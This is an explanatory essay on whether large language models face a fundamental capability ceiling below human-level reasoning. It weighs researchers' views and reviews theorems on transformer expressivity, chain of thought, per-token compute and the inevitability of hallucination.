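# Will large language models hit a fundamental capability ceiling, and who has to prove it?

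## What a capability ceiling would be, and what an argument for one must show

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then, in most cases, on tasks, feedback or both. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. The models have improved largely because developers scaled them, which means giving them more parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), more training data, or more computing power, either during training or for each answer. A capability ceiling is a level of ability that LLMs would not pass however far anyone scaled them.

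Researchers disagree about whether such a ceiling exists and whether it lies below human-level reasoning. Most of them use "human-level reasoning" to mean something like solving new problems across domains about as well as capable people do, though their exact thresholds differ. Some think LLMs cannot reach that level, while others think nobody has shown such a limit. Neither side can prove its case yet, and they often misunderstand each other because "LLMs will hit a wall" can refer to several quite different claims. Telling those claims apart requires some knowledge of how the models work.

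### How a large language model works

An LLM reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in real text. The measure of error, called the loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With base-2 logarithms, a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2 bits on that token, and a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit.

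Predicting text well takes more than grammar. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic (the company behind Claude), gave two examples in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. To continue "two plus two equals", a model needs the sum. To continue a story in which Mary leaves an object in a room and Chuck removes it without her seeing, it needs to keep track of what Mary believes.

Nearly all of today's LLMs are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position in the text draw on the positions before it. For position i and each position j up to i, the layer computes a score s(i, j), turns the scores into weights exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)) that add up to one, and uses these weights to combine the information from those positions. A second operation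 then processes each position separately. Older designs, such as recurrent networks, compressed all the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. Amodei told Patel that some things are very hard to represent without the transformer's ability to draw on text from far back.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence before it must produce a token. It can get around this limit with chain of thought, which means writing intermediate steps before its answer and reading them as it produces the next ones. A thousand tokens of working give it a thousand passes through the layers instead of one. People do something similar when they multiply two four-digit numbers on paper because they can't do it in their heads.

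Developers have also found a way to train models to use such working well. Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model r1. It took an existing model, gave it many hard problems, and trained it to do more of what it did when it got the answer right and less of what it did when it got the answer wrong. This is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which rewards a model for answers that a program can verify, such as a number that matches the solution or code that passes its tests. Carlini, who studies the security of machine-learning systems and was about to join Anthropic when he wrote, sees little fundamental difference between this and how AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. The method rewards any route to a correct answer, whether or not a human has written it down, so anyone who argues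 that LLMs can only imitate their training text has to account for this stage of training.

As models get bigger and train on more data, their loss falls smoothly, and researchers describe the fall with fitted formulas called scaling laws. Nobody has a satisfying explanation of why this happens. When Patel asked Amodei, he called it almost entirely an empirical fact. He tentatively suggested that language contains a few very common regularities, such as nouns going with verbs, and a long tail of rarer and subtler ones, and that models learn more of the tail with each tenfold increase in scale.

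Scaling laws predict a model's average loss, but not when it will learn to add or to program, and a smooth loss curve is weak evidence about which ability will come next. Such abilities have sometimes appeared abruptly, but Amodei pointed to evidence that the underlying improvement is more gradual. The probability a model gives to the right answer to a sum climbs from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model starts getting the sum right. The loss on that answer falls from about 20 bits to about 10, while the score on a test that only marks answers right or wrong stays close to zero. A flat test score is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped improving.

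### Four claims about where LLMs will stop

One claim is that LLMs face a fundamental limit below human level, set by what they are or how they learn, that even unlimited money and chips would not overcome. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds this view. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers LLMs a dead end, and the Chinese news report *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (IT之家, 2026) reports him as saying that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

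A practical limit is a halt in progress caused by a shortage of data, chips, power, money or time. Carlini describes one most fully, as one of two futures he finds possible. He compares it to the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget was 0.1% in 1958, grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four. It soon fell by half and never recovered, and the moon landings stopped after 1972, though someone extrapolating from that decade of growth would have expected moon bases. He argues that LLMs have also advanced by brute force. The most expensive training run of 2019 cost some tens of thousands of dollars, and five years later the largest cost tens of millions. If investors lost patience, progress would slow, and nobody would learn what larger models could have done.

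Returns can also shrink without ever stopping. Suppose ability rose by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, so that a = k · log C. Ability would then have no ceiling, but each step would cost ten times as much as the last, and eventually nobody could pay for the next one. Suppose instead that a = A − B/C^α, with A, B and α positive. The gains also shrink, but ability never gets past A. Over a few orders of magnitude, noisy measurements may fit both curves about equally well, which is one reason people easily mistake shrinking returns for a ceiling. Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, a widely discussed post on the forum LessWrong, expects "steep diminishing returns" from larger models. His evidence includes GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had just released and which seemed to him only subtly better than GPT-4.

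Ruthenis does expect shrinking returns, but his main claim is that LLMs will keep making progress in a direction that does not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do intellectual work across the board about as well as people can. He declines to call this a plateau. He accepts the scaling laws and objects only that they measure how well a model predicts text, not general intelligence. He thinks LLMs can solve separate problems whose solutions were in their training data, along with problems very similar to those, and that more training adds more such problems. Reinforcement learning makes models reliable at particular tasks where answers are easy to check, but he expects little of that to carry over to other tasks.

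This is subtler than the claim that LLMs will hit a wall, but it still assumes a limit somewhere. If LLMs kept improving at everything, including whatever general intelligence consists of, they would eventually become generally intelligent. So at least one necessary ability has to stop improving, or improve too slowly to matter, and a defender of the view needs to say which. Ruthenis names agency, by which he means staying on target through a long task after it has grown more complicated than any template the model has memorised. In March 2025 he thought LLMs were no better at this than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had been. He cited programming agents that broke down once a codebase became complex enough, and game-playing agents that got stuck in loops. His position is testable, at least in principle, because one can measure how long a task agents can complete.

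Ruthenis has held to this view since. In a September 2025 comment under Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he called rapid progress "indisputable" and said he was surer than ever that LLMs would not scale to AGI, though he gave roughly a 20% chance that they would become a transformative or catastrophic technology anyway. In the original post, he also wrote that he did not expect longer chains of thought to solve mathematics, but that if they did, it might invalidate his other predictions. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which he had produced with Claude. The announcement does not establish that the proof is correct, and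 proving one theorem would not amount to solving mathematics, but it is much closer to the exception Ruthenis described than anything that existed when he wrote the post.

Amodei takes the opposite view. When Patel asked him in 2023 what he would conclude if scaling stalled before human level, he distinguished practical problems, such as running out of data or compute, from a problem with "the fundamental theory". He said he would not bet on the practical ones and would be very surprised by a wall unrelated to the architecture, because the things models could not do no longer seemed to him different in kind from the things they could. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow" for AI scaling* (2026) quotes him as still seeing nothing slowing down. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he points out that within four years models went from barely producing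 a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei runs a company that sells LLMs, so he has an interest in the answer. Still, the change in programming is real progress in an area people once thought would be a natural stopping place, though it cannot settle the matter against Ruthenis, who also expected progress.

### Towers, balloons and the moon

Carlini uses an analogy to show what a good argument for a fundamental limit would look like. If you want to reach the moon, building taller towers gets you closer, and a hot air balloon goes far higher than any tower, but neither will ever get you there because you need a rocket. Perhaps LLMs, like the balloon, are a real advance but the wrong kind of machine for the goal.

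The trouble, as he sees it, is that known physical laws explain why towers and balloons fail. A balloon rises only while it weighs less than the air it displaces. Air thins out with height, so balloons stop after some tens of kilometres, and the moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. Nobody knows a similar law for LLMs. Instead, people have named a series of things they thought LLMs could not do, and LLMs have since done several of them.

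This does not show that no such law exists. An eighteenth-century balloonist could have correctly said that no known law stopped him from reaching the moon, but the thinning of the air with height would still have stopped him. Carlini would probably agree. He writes that he still believes something fundamental will get in the way of exponential growth in what LLMs can do. He admits that he has no idea what it will be, and that his only evidence is the general experience that scaling anything across many orders of magnitude turns up problems nobody foresaw. He also leaves open who has the burden of proof.

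The argument about balloons works so well for four reasons. The law it relies on applies to real balloons, flown the way people actually fly them. The law stops them far short of the moon. It does not stop rockets, which need no air to hold them up. And it also limits bigger balloons made of better fabric. If we replace the balloon with LLMs and the rocket with human beings, we get four conditions that an argument for a fundamental limit below human level must meet. Carlini does not list these conditions himself, but they summarize what his comparison requires. He discusses most of the failed arguments below.

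1. The limit must hold for the system as people use it. Here is an argument that fails: "A transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so an LLM cannot solve problems that need more steps than that." The premise is true. The conclusion follows only for an LLM that has to answer at once, and LLMs can write out a chain of thought first. This is a common slip, from "cannot do X by means Y" to "cannot do X". The same slip takes people from "text alone will not get a model to human level" to "LLMs will not get there", although developers also train LLMs by reinforcement learning, and from "an LLM makes mistakes in long multiplication" to "an LLM cannot multiply", although it can write a short program and run it.

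2. The limit must matter at realistic problem sizes. "An LLM can take in only a finite amount of text, so it can never be a fully general computer" fails here. In the strict sense it is correct, since a fully general computer (a Turing machine, in the theory of computation) has unlimited memory. But a laptop has finite memory as well, and nobody concludes that laptops are useless for hard problems. When Carlini wrote, models could process a few hundred thousand tokens at a time, which he thought large enough for the limit to be irrelevant in practice. To meet this condition, an argument would have to show that the limit already takes effect on problems of the size that people solve.

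3. The limit must not bind humans equally. "LLMs sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, so they cannot reach human level" fails, because people do so too. Carlini notes that no one expects every answer on a programming forum to be correct. It is possible to lean on this reply too hard, though. Ruthenis considers it invalid as a defence of how uneven LLMs are. A person who can do one task can generally do a very similar one, he says, whereas an LLM may be superb at the first and hopeless at the second. If that is right, then an argument from unevenness can meet this condition where an argument from mere error cannot.

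4. The limit must survive more scale and modest redesign. Carlini supplies the failed argument from his own past: around 2021 it seemed obvious to him that a model trained on next-token prediction could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. Later models could. Redesign matters as much as size. When Patel pressed him to explain an imaginary wall, Amodei guessed at a fault in next-word prediction itself: the tokens that matter most for expert programming are rare, so an average over all tokens might drown them out. Suppose he was right. That would limit models trained only in this way, and the remedy he named was reinforcement learning, which developers have since adopted on a large scale.

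An argument that fails one of these conditions may still establish something. The point about fixed computation per token is true of transformers that answer immediately. If every argument so far fails, then nobody has shown that LLMs cannot reach human level, though they may still be unable to.

The fourth condition also requires judgement, because nobody has fixed how much redesign counts as modest. Ruthenis expects someone to find an approach that does lead to AGI, probably in the 2030s, and allows that it may be only a slight tweak to the LLM architecture. If it is, some people will say that LLMs had a fundamental limit and others that they needed only a small repair, even though both groups would agree on every fact about the machine. Carlini's vacuum tube example is clearer. Physics forbids fitting a million tubes into a square inch, but this limit didn't stop computers from improving,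 because engineers replaced the tubes with transistors, which no one calls modified vacuum tubes.

### Human level at what?

Another difficulty is that "human level" has no agreed meaning. NDTV notes that neither AGI nor superintelligence has a universally accepted threshold, and it reports a dispute in which Elon Musk and LeCun applied different standards to the same technology. After the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while fully autonomous driving still does not exist despite billions of hours of training data. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* (2026) also disputes statements by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, longtime head of the chip maker Nvidia, that AGI is already here.

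Carlini would rather drop the phrase "human level", because it could mean playing chess as a human does or playing it better. He prefers to ask whether models can do specific useful tasks. Amodei made a related point to Patel in 2023. He had once expected machines to pass quickly through the human range, from the least able person to Einstein, but he saw that the range is wide and that models enter it at different times for different tasks. Models were then close to superhuman at writing a page without the letter E, but they made silly mistakes in simple proofs. Three years later, proofs are among the things they do best, so even their relative strengths in 2023 were a poor guide to where they would stop improving.

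What counts as a ceiling depends on what "human level" means. If it means matching capable people at every kind of thinking, and learning new skills from as little practice as they need, then a single lasting gap, say in learning to drive, is a ceiling below human level, even for a system that proves famous theorems. If it means being worth as much as a human worker, a gap matters only if it keeps models from doing paid work, and a system with several permanent gaps could still reach human level. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) uses roughly this second test. He argues that if models were really at the level of AGI, firms would be paying trillions of dollars a year for their output.

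Patel also defends people who raise the bar for AGI as models improve, though he concedes that the complaint against them is often fair. He has a point, because a test that looked like a good sign of general intelligence, as chess did, may turn out to have measured something narrower once a machine passes it. But a claim about a ceiling is empty if its author can raise the ceiling whenever a model reaches it. Carlini therefore asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name a line now, and to pick one that would change their mind if a model crossed it.

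## Theorems about what transformers can compute

Theoretical computer scientists have proved theorems about several lines of the kind Carlini asks for. Their field, computational complexity theory, sorts problems by how much time, memory or circuitry a machine needs as its inputs get longer. These theorems are the most rigorous evidence for a limit on transformers, but most of those that show what transformers can't do apply to a transformer that has to answer immediately, which today's LLMs rarely have to do.

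### A single pass as a shallow circuit

A transformer runs its layers one after another, so one with 100 layers computes each token in 100 rounds. A longer prompt adds positions that it processes in parallel, but no more rounds. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) give this as the reason theorists compare transformers with circuits rather than with machines that read a text symbol by symbol.

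A circuit is a network of simple gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. For example, a gate that checks for at most three ones outputs 0 on the input 110011, which has four. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for every length n. TC0 is the class of problems that a family of threshold circuits can solve when size grows no faster than some fixed power of n and depth stays constant. Adding a long column of numbers and multiplying two long numbers are both in TC0.

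Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC0. They assumed that the number of layers is fixed, that every value inside the model fits into a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens, and that the model's internal functions need no more memory than that. These assumptions are generous, since real models use 16 or 32 bits per number however long the prompt is.

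The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit. A function of c · log n bits has only 2^(c · log n) = n^c possible inputs, so a circuit of depth 3 can store the function as a lookup table. Attention also has to add up contributions from n positions, which threshold gates can do in some constant depth a. For d layers, the total depth is 3 + (9 + 2a) · d. With 100 layers, that is 903 + 200a, regardless of prompt length.

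If some standard conjectures hold, no such pass can solve every system of linear equations, or decide for every logical formula whether anything satisfies it. Developers can train transformers on huge amounts of text because the computation runs in parallel, but Merrill and Sabharwal also speculated about a "parallelism tradeoff", in which any equally parallel design may have the same weakness. This would be a serious candidate for a fundamental limit, because adding parameters never takes a model out of TC0.

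The paper states that its result applies only to exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs. The result also does not cover chain of thought, in which a model reads its own earlier output.

### Following five objects through their swaps

Five objects start in a row, A B C D E. Swapping the objects in positions 1 and 2 gives B A C D E. Swapping those in 2 and 3 then gives B C A D E, swapping 1 and 5 gives E C A D B, and swapping 3 and 4 gives E C D A B. The task is to give the final row for any list of n swaps.

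Done this way, the task takes n rounds, one after another. A team could do it faster by having one person combine the first two swaps into a single rearrangement while another combines the next two, and so on, and then combining the results in pairs until one remains. A thousand swaps take ten rounds, because 2^10 = 1,024, and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows very slowly with the number of swaps, but a transformer's number of layers is fixed.

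Some similar tasks have a shortcut. You can tell whether a lamp is on after n presses of its switch by checking whether n is odd, and threshold gates can count in constant depth. This works because all the presses are alike, whereas swaps differ and their order matters. A cleverer shortcut still exists for four objects, but nobody has found one for five.

There is good reason to think nobody will find a constant-depth solution to the swap task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, draw on a 1986 theorem by David Barrington about NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log n. Barrington showed that a constant-depth circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into a problem about rearranging five objects. He allowed arbitrary rearrangements, but any of them can be made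 with at most four swaps, so the version with swaps is just as hard. A constant-depth solution to the swap task would therefore give a constant-depth solution to everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

So the claim is conditional. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with fixed depth and log precision can do the swap task in one pass at every length. Other well-known examples are conditional too. *Let Me Think!* (2025) notes that a conjecture also underlies the claim that a single pass cannot tell whether two points in a network are connected.

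The words "at every length" also matter, because the failure may begin only at very large sizes. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that for any number of layers d, there is a transformer that decides connectivity in every network of up to 2^((d − 20)/2) points. With 60 layers, that is 2^20, or about a million points. This transformer is a construction on paper, and some of its attention heads attend in both directions along the text, so the result does not show what a trained LLM does. But it does mean the theorem alone cannot show that a model with dozens of layers will fail on networks of ordinary size.

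### Limits that need no conjecture

Stricter assumptions about arithmetic make the conjecture unnecessary. Li and colleagues studied transformers that use a fixed number of bits and round after every addition, as real hardware does. They proved that one pass then falls within AC0, which is like TC0 but has only AND, OR and NOT gates. Mathematicians have long known that AC0 circuits cannot tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The swap task includes that problem if a step may also leave the row alone, because each 1 can stand for swapping the first two objects and each 0 for doing nothing. These transformers therefore provably fail the swap task in one pass when the input is long enough.

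*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves its result without relying on a conjecture or assuming fixed precision. The task is a chain of lookups. For example, to name the landlord of Anna's boss, you look up her boss in one table and then that person's landlord in another. The paper's version has L lookups, each of which needs the previous result and a piece of the question. The prompt gives the tables in reverse order and puts the question last. Since every position can attend only to earlier text, the positions that hold a table have no information about which of its entries will matter. Later positions have to retrieve those entries, and they can retrieve only a limited amount per layer.

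How much they can fetch depends on the model's width, meaning the product H · d · p of the number of attention heads, the dimension of each head and the bits per number. Chen and colleagues proved that a transformer with L layers cannot do the task if this product is at most n^(2^(−4L)). One extra layer makes the task easy, even for a narrow model. A single layer with chain of thought is also enough.

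The theorem is a mathematical advance, but it applies only to prompts far longer than any real model can handle. For a transformer with 32 heads of 128 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the product of these three values is 65,536, or 2^16. With two layers, the exponent 2^(−8) is 1/256, so the theorem applies only if the prompt has at least 2^(16 × 256) = 2^4096 tokens, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each further layer multiplies the exponent 4096 by 16. The theorem proves that depth matters and that chain of thought helps, but it doesn't identify any prompt on which an actual LLM must fail.

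### What changes when the model writes down its steps

A transformer that may write before it answers can solve the swap task by writing a row with the new order after each swap: B A C D E, then B C A D E, then E C A D B, then E C D A B. Each new row depends on the previous row and the next swap in the prompt. Attention can fetch both, and applying one swap to five objects is a small, fixed-size computation that fits easily into one pass. A thousand swaps therefore require a thousand rows, but no more layers than four swaps do.

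Li and colleagues proved a general version of this. A transformer of constant depth that writes T intermediate tokens can do whatever a circuit with T gates can do, however deep the circuit is. In their construction, each token records the output of one gate. To compute the next gate, the model attends to the two recorded values that feed into it. Writing a value down puts it back at the bottom of the stack of layers, so the next pass can build on it with its full depth. (They allow a different transformer for each input length, which makes the result somewhat weaker than it sounds.)

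*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves a similar result with one transformer for all input lengths. The transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token per step of the machine. Each token records what the machine wrote, which way it moved and what state it entered. Attention adds up the past moves to find the machine's current place on its tape, then retrieves whatever the machine last wrote there. The number of tokens written then determines what the transformer can compute, as this table shows for inputs of length n.

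| Written steps | What Merrill and Sabharwal proved |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with about log n memory |
| About n | At least every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once, including the swap task |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the class P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by some fixed power of n. It includes sorting, finding routes and solving linear equations, so transformers that write enough text can solve some of the problems usually given as examples of what they cannot do. The construction relies on some convenient assumptions, such as attention that spreads evenly over the best-matching positions and a slightly altered normalisation step. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues,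 2025) later extended universality to softmax attention, which LLMs use.

Experiments on small models agree with the theory. Li and colleagues trained transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Models that had to answer immediately mostly scored around 20%, the rate for guessing among five positions, even when the training data included the intermediate rows as extra labels. Models that wrote out the intermediate rows solved the task. This control rules out the simpler explanation that writing out the rows helps only by giving the model more to learn from.

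He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Ceiling of a Task* that erasing a model's chain, or replacing it with filler, reduces the model's accuracy to what a shallow circuit could achieve, however the model was trained. They tested this on the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps, where a shallow circuit can only guess (still assuming, for log-precision models, that TC0 and NC1 differ). Four-layer models trained with a chain solved every length tested, up to 128 steps, but dropped to chance when the chain was removed. Models trained without a chain did well on short inputs but failed on longer ones, and those with more layers handled longer inputs before failing.

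He and colleagues also erased the chains of open-weight reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. The drop does not prove that the problems need serial work, because nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on them, and the models may have learned to depend on their chains. But it means we can infer very little from a limit on single passes about how well these models do mathematics when they can write out their reasoning.

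### Steps, memory and learning

A chain of thought of only about log n tokens, where n is the input length, does not take a transformer beyond what shallow circuits can compute, because there are so few possible chains that a shallow circuit could check them all in parallel. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, worked out how many steps various tasks need. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) lists some of the known bounds, including at least on the order of n steps for multiplication and for deciding whether a count is odd or even. These bounds apply to transformers with hard attention, which looks only at the best-matching positions and which practical LLMs do not use.

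A number of steps proportional to n is usually feasible, but higher powers of n may not be. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for finding a path through a network takes about n² steps, so a network description of 10,000 tokens would require about 100 million written tokens. They call running a polynomial number of passes through a large model "likely intractable in practice". This is a practical limit in the sense of the previous section, and cheaper computing would raise it.

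A model can attend to only so much text at once, but it doesn't have to keep all its working in view. Once it has written E C A D B, it can discard every earlier row. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that the context window has to grow only with the memory a task needs (and the length of the input), not with the time it takes. The proof treats the window as a queue, with new tokens entering at one end and old ones leaving at the other. With a window that is polynomial in the length of the input, such a transformer can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class that an ordinary computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time.

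Whether a product works like this depends on the software around the model. *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management* (2026) discusses work by Dale Schuurmans, who argued that a fixed LLM becomes universal when connected to an external memory. He showed experimentally that a real LLM could carry out every single-step operation of a universal programming language, but did not prove how the transformer does so. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies models that summarise their own chains of thought, and *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) reviews work on agents that call a model repeatedly and keep notes and tools outside it.

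*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) describes two newer designs that gain depth without generating tokens. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters. A padded transformer appends blank symbols to the prompt, which gives it more positions to compute in. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a transformer with enough padding can solve the problems in NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly, if its number of loops grows like a power of log n. NC includes the swap task, and the loops can carry out its rounds of pairwise combining. Chain of thought is more powerful if the usual conjectures hold, but it has to produce its tokens one at a time.

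All these positive results show that suitable parameters exist, but none shows that training will find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal say of their own results. Amiri and colleagues note evidence that transformers in practice need written steps even for multiplication, which is in TC0, so the circuit theorems don't rule out doing it in a single pass. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) finds that transformers can learn a general method for deciding whether two points are connected, but only from the right training data. Universality alone therefore doesn't show that LLMs will reach human level, just as it doesn't show that an old home computer with enough memory will prove theorems by itself.

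### The argument from compute per token

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue for a limit by counting the operations a model performs. To process N tokens, each represented by d numbers, attention takes on the order of N² · d operations, regardless of what the tokens are. In their measurements, a small Llama model performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether it asked for an explanation of renewable energy or the solution to an equation. They conclude that if a prompt contains a task that needs more than order N² · d operations, an LLM "will unavoidably hallucinate". Their proof cites the 1965 time-hierarchy theorem, by which a computer given more time can solve strictly more problems.

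The argument is right that a model that must answer with a single token cannot do a task that needs more computation than one pass provides, because no machine can finish a job in fewer steps than the job requires. But N² · d is the amount of computation needed to produce one token, and an answer can have thousands. One of the paper's examples is to list every string of k symbols from a given set. With the symbols a and b and k = 3, there are eight strings, and a model can write them out. A longer list takes more tokens, and the model gets another pass for each one. The paper also says that a model cannot give the number of such strings, but that number is n^k for a set of n symbols, and finding it doesn't require listing them.

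Their matrix example fails even if we count only a single pass. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. But the prompt has to contain all 2n² numbers in the two matrices, so N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴. With n = 100, the multiplication needs a million operations, and the pass provides at least 400 million times d. An LLM may still get the product wrong, but a shortage of operations can't be the reason. It is better to count rounds, as Merrill and Sabharwal do. By that measure matrix multiplication is one of the easy cases, because every entry is a sum of products that circuits can compute in parallel.

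The Sikkas' definition of hallucination also makes their theorem hard to refute. It counts a correct answer as a hallucination if the model got it by accident, without properly carrying out the task. A correct answer is therefore evidence against the theorem only if one can also show how the model reached it.

They do consider reasoning models, and promise a more rigorous analysis later. They give two reasons for doubting that extra tokens help. The first is that the basic operation still has the same complexity. That is true of any computer. A laptop's processor does a fixed amount of work per cycle and solves hard problems by running for many cycles, and the theorems on chain of thought show that transformers can do the same. The second reason is better. They argue that the token budget is much too small for many complex tasks, and cite Apple's experiments with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.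 But this limits how many tokens a model gets, not what a transformer could compute with more of them. They also grant that several LLMs working together can do more than one. If so, it is hard to see why one LLM that runs several times and reads its own earlier output could not.

The paper's last example is checking that a given route through 20 cities is the shortest. Without shortcuts, this means comparing it with about 10^17 other routes, by the paper's calculation. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have used a shortcut that takes around n² · 2^n operations for n cities, or some 400 million for 20. An LLM with access to a computer could write and run a program that uses it.

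No known method quickly finds the shortest route through several hundred cities on every possible map, and that applies to people as much as to LLMs. More generally, a transformer that writes polynomially many tokens cannot solve problems outside P, and many famous problems in scheduling, planning and logic probably lie outside it. People don't solve all large instances of those problems either. They settle for a decent schedule, use the special features of a particular case, or buy software, and LLMs can do any of these. To use problems outside P to prove that LLMs can't reach human level, someone would first have to show that human brains can solve them.

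### How the theorems fare against the four conditions

The TC0 theorem does best on the condition that a limit must survive more scale, which many weaker arguments fail. A transformer with ten times the parameters or layers is still in TC0. But the limit does not survive even a redesign as modest as looping the same layers. The speculation about parallelism would cover looped models too, if it ruled out anything that runs one step after another. But chain of thought already gets most of the benefit of both parallel and serial computation. When developers train a model on finished text, all the steps are there, so the model can process them in parallel. It has to work serially only when it writes new ones.

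The theorem more clearly fails the condition that a limit must hold for the system as people use it, because people let LLMs write out their steps. The limit also applies to humans more than it may seem, since nobody can glance at a thousand swaps and name the final row. People go through them one by one too, often on paper. Their one advantage is that they can take many steps silently, while an ordinary transformer can add steps only by writing tokens. That may matter for speed or cost, but it doesn't make the task impossible for the transformer.

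Chen and colleagues' result does not come close to applying at realistic problem sizes, and it also no longer holds when models use chain of thought. The lower bounds on the number of written steps are more promising because they apply to models that reason in writing. But a bound proportional to n is no obstacle for problems of the size people work on, and a person multiplying by hand also writes more as the numbers get longer.

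A theorem that met all four conditions would have to identify a task that people can do at a reasonable size but that would take every transformer impractically many steps, even with loops, notes and tools. No such theorem exists, and one would be hard to find because transformers can simulate Turing machines. If any computer program could do the task in t steps, some transformer could do it in about t written tokens. The task would therefore have to be one that people do quickly but no program could do in a reasonable time, which would be a limit on computers in general rather than on LLMs in particular. A defender of a fundamental limit is better off arguing that training cannot find the right transformer, even though it exists.

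## Theorems about learning, error and reliability

Other theorems concern what models can learn and how often they will be wrong. People have used them to argue that every LLM must sometimes state falsehoods, that learning human-like behaviour from examples would take impossibly long, and that small errors add up until long tasks fail. Few of these theorems depend on the transformer design, so a new architecture would not necessarily avoid them. But many also apply to people, which makes them weaker evidence of a limit specific to LLMs.

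### A truth built to contradict every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) sets out to prove that every LLM will hallucinate, meaning state plausible falsehoods. In the paper's formal world, a function f assigns exactly one correct answer to each of infinitely many questions. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with f on at least one question.

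The proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists all the models, at every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the correct answer to s₀ as something other than h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than h₁'s, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. To make every model wrong infinitely often, the proof defines the correct answer to each question sᵢ to differ from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ. Model h₅, for example, is then wrong about s₅ and every question after it. More training doesn't help, because the list already includes the later stages.

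Xu and colleagues' proof is correct, but it doesn't justify their conclusion that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world. They base that conclusion on their formal world being part of the real one. They proved that for any model, someone can define a set of "correct" answers that the model gets wrong. If the model h₀ answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, someone can define the ground truth f to give a different answer. The proof doesn't show that the actual truth about geography or medicine has this pattern.

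The construction also works on anything that answers questions. If we wrote down what a careful scholar would say to each question, we could define f to give different answers. The proof requires the models to be computable only so that f will be computable too. So even if human minds can do things that no computer can, there is some f that every human being gets wrong.

Xu and colleagues consider models that decline to answer. A model that never answers never hallucinates, but however often a model says "I don't know", any answer it gives to a question outside its training data is wrong in some formal world. They also accept that their theorem for individual models does not apply when a model gets information about f from a source other than training examples, such as a database or a search engine. Many products built on LLMs have such tools.

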